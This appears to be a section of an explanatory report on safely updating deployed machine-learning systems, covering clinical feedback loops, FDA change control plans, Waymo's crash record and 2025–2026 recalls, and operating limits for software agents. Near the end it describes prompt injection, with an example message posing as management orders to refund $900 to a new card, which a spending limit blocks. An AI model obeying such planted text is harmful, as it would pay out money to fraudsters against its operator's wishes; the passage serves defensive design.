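A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's effects enter its next training data. For example, a hospital might give extra treatment to any patient whose predicted risk of deteriorating is above 40 percent. In one group of patients, 60 percent would deteriorate without the treatment and 30 percent with it.

1. Version 1 predicts a risk of 60 percent. Staff treat the patients, and 30 percent deteriorate.
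2. Version 2 learns from those records and predicts 30 percent. Staff stop the treatment, and 60 percent deteriorate.
3. Version 3 learns from the new records and predicts 60 percent again.

Every second version leads to 30 avoidable deteriorations per 100 such patients, although each one fits its training data perfectly. Simulations by Ansari and colleagues show that treatment can strongly distort such records. To break the loop, developers need to record who received treatment and train the model to predict the risk without it, which requires an estimate of how well the treatment works.

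A different loop arises when a program determines which patients doctors examine. In the earlier cancer example, doctors found the 60 cancers that the program flagged and missed the other 9. If developers retrain on these records, those 9 patients are labeled healthy, and the next version learns to give similar patients low scores. If each version misses another 13 percent, the number of cancers found falls from 60 to 52 and then to 45, while the hospital's records still show that the program found every known cancer. Auditing a random sample of unflagged scans would provide some of the missing labels.

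Robots can have a similar problem if they use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors in such a model can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates. For example, a robot that wrongly predicts that a route is blocked will avoid it, so it never collects the data that would correct the prediction. To collect that data, developers can occasionally send the robot down such routes under supervision.

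### Silent run, staged release and rollback

In a silent run, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but nobody sees or acts on its answers. Over eight weeks, the old scanners in the example take 3,000 X-rays. If the two versions differ as often as in the regression tests, they disagree on 5 percent, or about 150. Each answer is either "fracture" or "no fracture", so exactly one version is right in each disagreement. Radiologists can therefore compare the versions by reading 150 X-rays instead of 3,000. For the new scanner, radiologists already read every X-ray, so their reports provide the correct answers.

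Outcomes can be misleading in a silent run when staff act on the old version's warnings. If staff save a patient whom the new version did not flag, the new version appears to have been right. Having experts review the cases where the two versions disagree avoids this error.

A silent run also can't show how people will respond to the new version, or what would happen if a car took a different path. A staged release tests the update on a few users first. Suppose a company supplies its fracture program to 200 hospitals, each with 500 X-rays a week, and an update causes serious harm once in 10,000 X-rays. Releasing it everywhere would harm about ten patients in the first week, while releasing it to two hospitals would harm one patient every ten weeks on average.

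A two-week trial in these two hospitals would show no serious harm about 82 percent of the time. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 X-rays without serious harm rule out only rates above 1 in 667. A staged release reveals common faults quickly and limits the damage from rare ones, but an uneventful first stage is weak evidence of safety. Companies learn more from the first stage if they choose the early hospitals at random and compare them with the others in the same weeks, because a change in the season or the patients affects both groups.

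A rollback returns users to the old version, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Teams should set the conditions for a rollback before release, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. For instance, they might decide to roll back if doctors in any hospital reject 20 percent more answers. They also need to keep the old model, its settings and its data formats. A rollback brings back the old errors too, so the hospitals in the example would have to exclude the new scanner again, and doctors would need to know which version they were using.

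### Locked, periodic and continuous updating

| | Locked model | Periodic retraining | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | None after release | New version every few weeks or months | After every case or small batch |
| Main advantage | Evidence about the model accumulates | Engineers can test each version before use | Fastest response to drift |
| Main risk | Errors grow as conditions change | Errors persist between versions; each update can cause flips | Forgetting and feedback loops can take effect before anyone notices |

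Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI-enabled medical devices on the US market were "locked". A locked model is easier to evaluate but not necessarily safer, because its calibration can still drift, as it did in Kopanitsa's four unchanged clinical systems.

A model that learns continuously has no fixed version to test in a silent run or release in stages. An attacker can also influence it by supplying misleading cases. Its speed advantage over periodic retraining depends on how soon the correct answers arrive. If a hospital confirms diagnoses after eight weeks, a continuously learning model is at least eight weeks behind, and monthly retraining would add little to the delay.

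Developers can lock the model and let the system adjust only a few parameters automatically within fixed limits. For example, a system might adjust its calibration temperature between 1 and 3, and engineers can test both limits before release. The adjustment can change which patients' scores exceed an alert threshold, so engineers need to test the alerts as well.

Periodic retraining is the most defensible choice for most safety-critical systems, with the interval set by how fast performance declines. If operators replace a version before it has run long enough to reveal its errors, they lose much of the benefit of monitoring. Evidence from the old version's use also applies only partly to the new one.

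### What research has added since 2019

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence that a learned component is safe, from data collection to deployment. It covers updating, either offline as maintenance or online while the system runs, and reports that there were few methods for assuring updates. Much of the later work on negative flips addresses part of this gap by providing a measure that developers can limit and training methods that reduce it.

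Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an update with no benefit passes by luck. If a developer tests 20 such updates, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. The paper develops guarantees that limit the system's rate of false positives, and the system can also defer a study to a human expert.

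Developers increasingly use language models as judges to choose between candidate versions. If the judge shares a mistake with a candidate, it may reward that mistake. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that manufacturers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge selected. The paper presents its requirements as proposals that still need testing. Several of its claims rest mainly on preprints, including the claim that judges from different model families share errors.

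### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device, and getting it can take months. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median review time of 151 days for AI-enabled devices that used the 510(k) route in 2024, which is the usual route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

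A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve future changes in advance, when it authorises the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. The guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. Plans are optional and have three parts:

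- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, and states whether it will be automatic or manual and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The protocol includes the criteria that the new version must meet.
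- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

The fracture program could have such a plan for new scanner models. The description would name the types of scanner, and the protocol might require 2,000 labelled images from each, an error rate of at most 6 percent on those images, and no more than a stated number of negative flips on the old scanners.

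The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each modified version with the original, unmodified device. This prevents small losses from adding up. If a rule allowed each version to be 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without breaking the rule.

One of the guidance's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A retrained version is 20 percent faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it and record the change in its own files. The manufacturer then wants to change the drug's dose. The plan doesn't cover this, and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the change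 needs a new submission.

A new submission is also likely to be necessary if a planned update misses its performance criteria or the manufacturer departs from the protocol. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Automatic updates are possible, but the FDA suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for them.

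The agency has not settled what evidence AI judges can provide. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, it asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, but doesn't state what evidence is needed for an update selected by an AI judge.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check before a product goes on the market, unless the provider defined the change in its original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be.

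### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, a program from the US company IMVARIA, helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only a CT scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program returns to version 1 when this information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

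| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program flagged | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Patients without the disease whom the program flagged | 29 of 217 | 26 of 217 |
| Total errors | 78 | 72 |

The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. Version 2 made six fewer errors, so it must have been right in eight of the ten disagreements and wrong in two. Its negative flip rate was therefore 2 in 300, or 0.7 percent.

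The published comparison gives a p-value of 1.00, which fits a test of how often each version flags a patient, since both flagged 63. Such a test does not measure accuracy. A test of the eight wins against two losses gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement may still be due to chance.

Under the plan, the team only had to show that version 2's sensitivity and specificity were no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1's. For sensitivity, 10 points is about 8 of the 83 patients with the disease, which is a generous allowance for a program that found only 34 of them. The team also reused the patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. This makes the comparison more precise, but a company that selects many successive versions on the same 300 patients will tend to choose versions that happen to suit those patients.

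### Uptake and recalls

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 (5.4 percent) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72 percent of these plans publicly reported all the recommended elements. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans (16.7 percent) among the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

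The two counts are hard to reconcile, probably because researchers identify plans in different ways. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its device summaries were inconsistent for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the public summaries stated how much drift would trigger retraining, so hospitals can't tell from them when a manufacturer would start the update loop.

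Manufacturers sometimes correct AI-enabled devices after release through recalls, which need not remove a product from use. Waymo, for example, has recalled its cars through software updates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3 percent, to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices, which supports close monitoring in the first year. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but this doesn't establish that the missing validation caused the recalls.

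Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after approval. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1 percent of standalone software. Many recalls have little to do with the learned component. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75 percent of 113 recalls to software issues, which include losing scans or sending them to several patients.

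The figures are weak evidence about the danger of updates. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the four main categories of cause account for 180 of the 182 recalls, leaving at most two for changes after release. The study left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. The data also cannot show whether plans make devices safer. At a recall rate of about 5 percent, the 43 devices with plans in Dabek's study would have about two recalls, too few for a useful comparison with other devices.

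## Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless taxis run on public streets that their operators don't control. US rules require the operators to report crashes, and people drive the same streets, so researchers can compare the taxis with human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest record. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week and operates in 15 markets.

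### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89 percent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
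|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on very few crashes. The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in three serious crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the human benchmark, so luck can't explain the gap.

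In percentage terms, Waymo's advantage is largest in single-vehicle crashes (2 injury crashes against 72 expected), at intersections (15 against 404) and with pedestrians (7 against 93). It is smallest in rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo adjusts them in three steps.

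1. **Matching vehicles and roads.** Analysts take state records from the counties where Waymo operates and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. Waymo counts its own cars in the second way, so the benchmark has to as well.
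2. **Correcting for unreported crashes.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Analysts therefore divide the number of reported injury crashes by 0.68. Without this step, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 percent instead of 82.
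3. **Weighting by place.** Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, the city average is 2.8. If Waymo does four fifths of its driving downtown, the right comparison is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

The benchmark still can't account for every relevant factor. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the mileage estimates are annual averages with no breakdown by time of day.

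### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that operators of driverless cars sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. These include incidents that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read every report and removed the crashes they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count.

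Of 736 crashes on public roads, 159 met this criterion, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car without a driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68 percent lower (95 percent range: 60 to 75). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same difference as in the company's own analysis.

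Judging reports in this way is subjective, but the results are plausible. Police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable and in 16 percent of those they excluded. The study also helps to explain the rear-end crashes, since in the two-vehicle cases another driver hit the back of a Waymo car 13 times and a Waymo car hit someone else twice.

The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 76 percent fewer, and only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap is probably due to Teoh and colleagues comparing Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which includes quieter suburbs. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on only two crashes.

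### Limits of the record

Neither analysis shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of also having none. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths. Its total has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that the system stays the same and causes no deaths over that distance.

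Waymo has changed its system many times. Its published rates pool all software versions, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for each. An update could therefore make the cars worse in some situation for weeks without visibly changing the pooled rates.

The record also covers a narrow set of conditions. The cars drove in mapped areas of cities with no appreciable snowfall, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Results from Phoenix don't predict how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

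About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This biases the comparison of injuries, though having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit. The empty cars can't account for most of the difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The human drivers in both comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than these drivers have doesn't by itself make a system "safe". The new global rules set a higher standard by requiring a system to match a competent human driver. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

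### Tesla and Zoox

Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Tesla went from 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). It carries passengers only in Texas and Florida. Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they started in Austin in mid-2025. That claim isn't comparable with Waymo's figures, which include crashes that other drivers caused. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

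Amazon's Zoox is also expanding but remains far smaller than Waymo. The IIHS data contain 53 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024, ten of them serious enough for a person to report. Without the mileage, these numbers don't show whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

### Five recalls in a year

Crash rates provide little evidence about rare situations, but recalls provide some. In a US recall, a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and explains how it will fix the problem. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can install new software or change where they may drive without asking anyone to visit a garage. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed at least five recalls.

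| Filed | Fault | Cars | First response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents in a federal query came after the update |
| 6 May 2026 | Slows down but doesn't stop for a flooded lane | 3,791 | Limits on places and weather, 20 April | A car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta in May |
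| 17 June 2026 | Drives into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted in May, new software from 16 June | New entries in October and November |
| 19 November 2026 | Drives into closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended | Permanent fix still in development on 20 November |
| 19 November 2026 | Moves off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | New software, completed on 6 November | No later reports so far |

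Each of the two November recalls covers all of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Freeways

Waymo began to carry passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said their car had sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

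Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and suspended its freeway rides nationwide. It found two causes, which could occur together. Some cars had not recognised the construction zone, and some had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards and so chose a closed lane. The seven entries on one day also show that several cars can make the same mistake at the same place because they all run the same software, a risk that human drivers don't pose to the same degree.

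Waymo's fix included new software that recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had already entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return to freeways in July.

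The improvement did not last. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to the recall filing as reported in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo narrowed its freeway operations on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a marked construction zone on 9 November. The company added more restrictions over the next two days.

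By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had begun to act. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November, and another that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day and filed the two recalls a week later.

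The department could restrict the service without closing it. It removed one part of the operational design domain (ODD) and left the city streets, as safety engineers would do with a system that fails under particular conditions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this firmer action than regulators had taken before, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expects the main loss to be convenient routes to airports.

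Waymo will find it hard to prove that the next fix works. Suppose its cars enter one in 5,000 of the closed freeway lanes they pass. By the 3/n rule, they would have to pass 15,000 closures without a mistake to show that a new version does better. In May, Waymo said its cars went through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Most were probably on city streets, so the number of freeway closures is probably much smaller. Waymo is continuing test drives with a human at the wheel, which can supply more cases.

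The ban may also make some trips less safe. Some passengers will now ride on the freeway with a human driver instead, and no published figures show whether human drivers or driverless cars crash less often there.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The miles driven by earlier versions could not have revealed this negative flip, an error in a situation that the previous version handled correctly.

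According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more common. By 17 November every car had corrected software, which prioritised staying put for the bus over getting out of its way. There had been no collisions.

The incidents continued, and on 1 December the school district in Austin, Texas, counted its 20th violation of the school year. The district had already asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district was asking for a temporary limit on the ODD, much like the one California later imposed on freeways, but Waymo treated the request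 as optional.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly stopped and flagged its uncertainty, and the error came from the remote employee.

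In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review had happened after the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update therefore did not end the problem, but it is unclear from that count whether the update reduced it, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year and Waymo's fleet grew. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

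### Floods, hand signals and dead traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars out of places and weather conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. The case shows that detecting an unusual hazard helps only if the planner then responds correctly.

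Limiting the domain was a quick but incomplete fix, because flash floods can occur outside the predicted places and times. A month later, a car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta and Waymo paused its service there, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). By October, Waymo said it had fixed the flooding problem.

The hand-signal recall followed a crash in May. A police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the road ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind them. The software had stopped following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

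During the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, the cars sent requests faster than remote staff could answer them. This and the Austin incident show that remote help can be late or wrong. Waymo's safety case therefore has to include its remote staff's error rate and capacity as well as the quality of its software.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone at drop-off time. Driving safely near children can require staying well below the speed limit, even when no traffic rule demands it.

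### Who found the failures

Waymo's monitoring worked in several of these cases. It detected the first school-bus event, and the company's safety committee met the day after the five Phoenix entries of 19 April and the day after the Bay Area entries. Limits on where the cars could drive took effect almost at once, while software changes took weeks or months.

Outsiders also found failures or pressed for a response to them. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. The video of a Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol spread on social media. A company that learned only from its own cars' records might miss failures that the software did not detect.

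Crash statistics would have revealed almost none of these failures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries into closed freeway lanes. Even if each had injured someone, adding them to the record through June would raise Waymo's rate only from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82 to 81 percent.

### Waymo's reading and Cummings's

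Waymo concludes from its crash record that its cars are already making roads safer where they operate. The company argues that, at millions of miles a week, its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights, and that their crash rate would not be so far below that of people if they couldn't handle many such situations. Waymo bases the decision to release a new version on tests against set criteria and on a safety case, and uses the crash figures as a later check on that process.

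The argument is convincing for hazards that are common enough to affect the crash rate. It is much weaker for closed freeway lanes, as the calculation above shows. The recalls are also evidence against the process that approved each version, since the August 2025 release passed Waymo's tests and the June 2026 fix failed on freeways.

Cummings's theory predicts that a car will do well at routine driving and fail when it must use expectations to fill in what its sensors miss. The case of the hidden police officer closely fits this prediction. A human driver knows that an officer behind a passing truck is still there and that the instruction still applies. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who regards autonomous cars as safer than human drivers, makes a similar point about freeways. He told a television station that the cars can identify everything on the road but often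 "can't understand context".

Other cases fit Cummings's theory less well. The car in the flood had detected the water, and the cars at the school buses had recognised the signals and stopped. Their software then gave priority to the wrong aim. Engineers can correct such priorities without collecting examples of every possible scene, and Waymo did so. But each correction settles one conflict between aims, and others can arise on the road, as when a patrol car slows traffic on a freeway. This supports her practical conclusion that fixing cases one at a time is not enough, even where her explanation of the cause is wrong.

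The two readings differ mainly over how much the remaining failures matter. According to Waymo, its car's systems for detecting and avoiding people still worked as it drove past a school bus. This may be why nobody was hurt. The same protection may be less reliable at freeway speed among workers and parked machinery. Eleven entries without a collision rule out only collision rates above about one in four per entry, so they don't show that such entries are harmless. Waymo plans to publish a separate freeway crash rate once its cars have driven enough freeway miles, which the suspension will delay.

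## General-purpose models and software agents

A taxi company decides which streets its driverless cars may use, but a company that offers a general-purpose model usually lets people ask it for almost anything. If the model also operates software tools, its output can send an email, change a database or pay out money.

### What changes when a model can act

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: a model, the software around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the task. The software determines which tools the model can use and which actions need approval. The same model can therefore be fairly harmless as a chatbot and dangerous with access to a company's bank account.

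Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially because a model's abilities depend on how people phrase their requests and which tools they connect. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also harder for these models than for a self-driving car. Developers train them in several stages on different data, and *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the resulting data mixture is often only partly observable. This leaves a novelty detector without a clear reference to compare inputs with. Some requests also need facts that no training can supply, such as whether a parcel arrived this morning.

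An agent that reads emails and web pages receives many inputs from strangers, and these arrive as text, just as its user's instructions do. In a *prompt injection*, a kind of adversarial input, someone hides instructions in such text to get the model to follow them.

An agent's wrong action takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can unsend an email or easily recover money from a fraudster. Errors are also more likely in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 82 percent of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a test of business workflows with a score of 69 percent, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The score is the share of each task's objectives that an agent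 completes without breaking the rules.

### Defining a domain for a general-purpose system

Engineers can still define an ODD for each use of a model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that evaluating a general-purpose model without an ODD is intractable because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than applying one test to every kind of vehicle.

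Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering the field of application, the people involved, the route by which a hazard arises, the protected characteristics of those it may harm (such as race or age), and the assets at stake. Assessors record the hazards in each combination of these factors. For example, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on skin tones that were rare in its training data. Assessors rate each hazard for severity and frequency, and developers add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The method does not specify how to estimate frequency, which is the hardest part for a new system.

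Several proposals from 2026 apply the ODD to an agent's actions as well as its uses. *SecODD* (2026) does this for an agent that defends a company's computer network. It defines the ODD as a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ assets × time windows × data sensitivity × responses

The symbol ⊆ means that only some of the possible combinations are allowed. For example, the agent might be allowed to disconnect an office laptop at any time, but a central server only during maintenance hours. The definition also lets the ODD expand temporarily when evidence justifies it. The agent could disconnect the server immediately if there were signs of a severe ransomware attack and a recent check had shown that the system was in a trusted state.

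*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) specifies a separate layer that blocks planned steps outside the operational design domain (ODD) and can switch the agent to a restricted mode or to its minimal risk condition. The ODD covers what the agent is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do, so a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor may still be barred from it at certain hours. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes putting such limits in an "Agentic Job Description", which states what information the agent works from, what it can act on, and how its actions are verified and approved.

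### A worked example: an agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer 1,000 refund requests a day. Its ODD might look like this.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Refunds for orders from the past 60 days |
| Permitted tools | Look up an order, read the returns policy, message the customer, request a refund, pass the case to staff |
| Spending limit | $50 per order and $5,000 per day without approval |
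| Confirmation step | An employee approves refunds between $50 and $500, and staff handle larger ones themselves |
| Log | The customer's message, the order data, the agent's request, the result and the model version |
| Undo | The shop holds each refund for 24 hours before paying it |
| Minimal risk condition | The agent stops requesting refunds and passes open cases to staff |

A customer asks for $32 back for a broken lamp. The agent finds the order, checks the policy and sends the order number and the amount to the shop's refund service, an ordinary program with written rules. The service checks that the order exists, that the amount is no higher than the price and that the request is within the limits. After 24 hours it refunds the card the customer used.

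Suppose another customer's message contains text that looks like an order from the shop's management to send $900 to a new card. Even if the model follows it, the payment fails, because $900 is over the limit and the refund tool has no field for a card number. As in the simplex architecture, the protection works because a simple program enforces the limit and the model can't change it.

Attackers can also stay within the limits, for instance by claiming $50 for undamaged goods from many accounts. In that case the spending limit and the holding period cap the damage:

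largest loss = daily limit × (days until staff notice − days of holding)

If staff notice after three days, the shop loses at most $5,000 × (3 − 1) = $10,000 in unapproved refunds.

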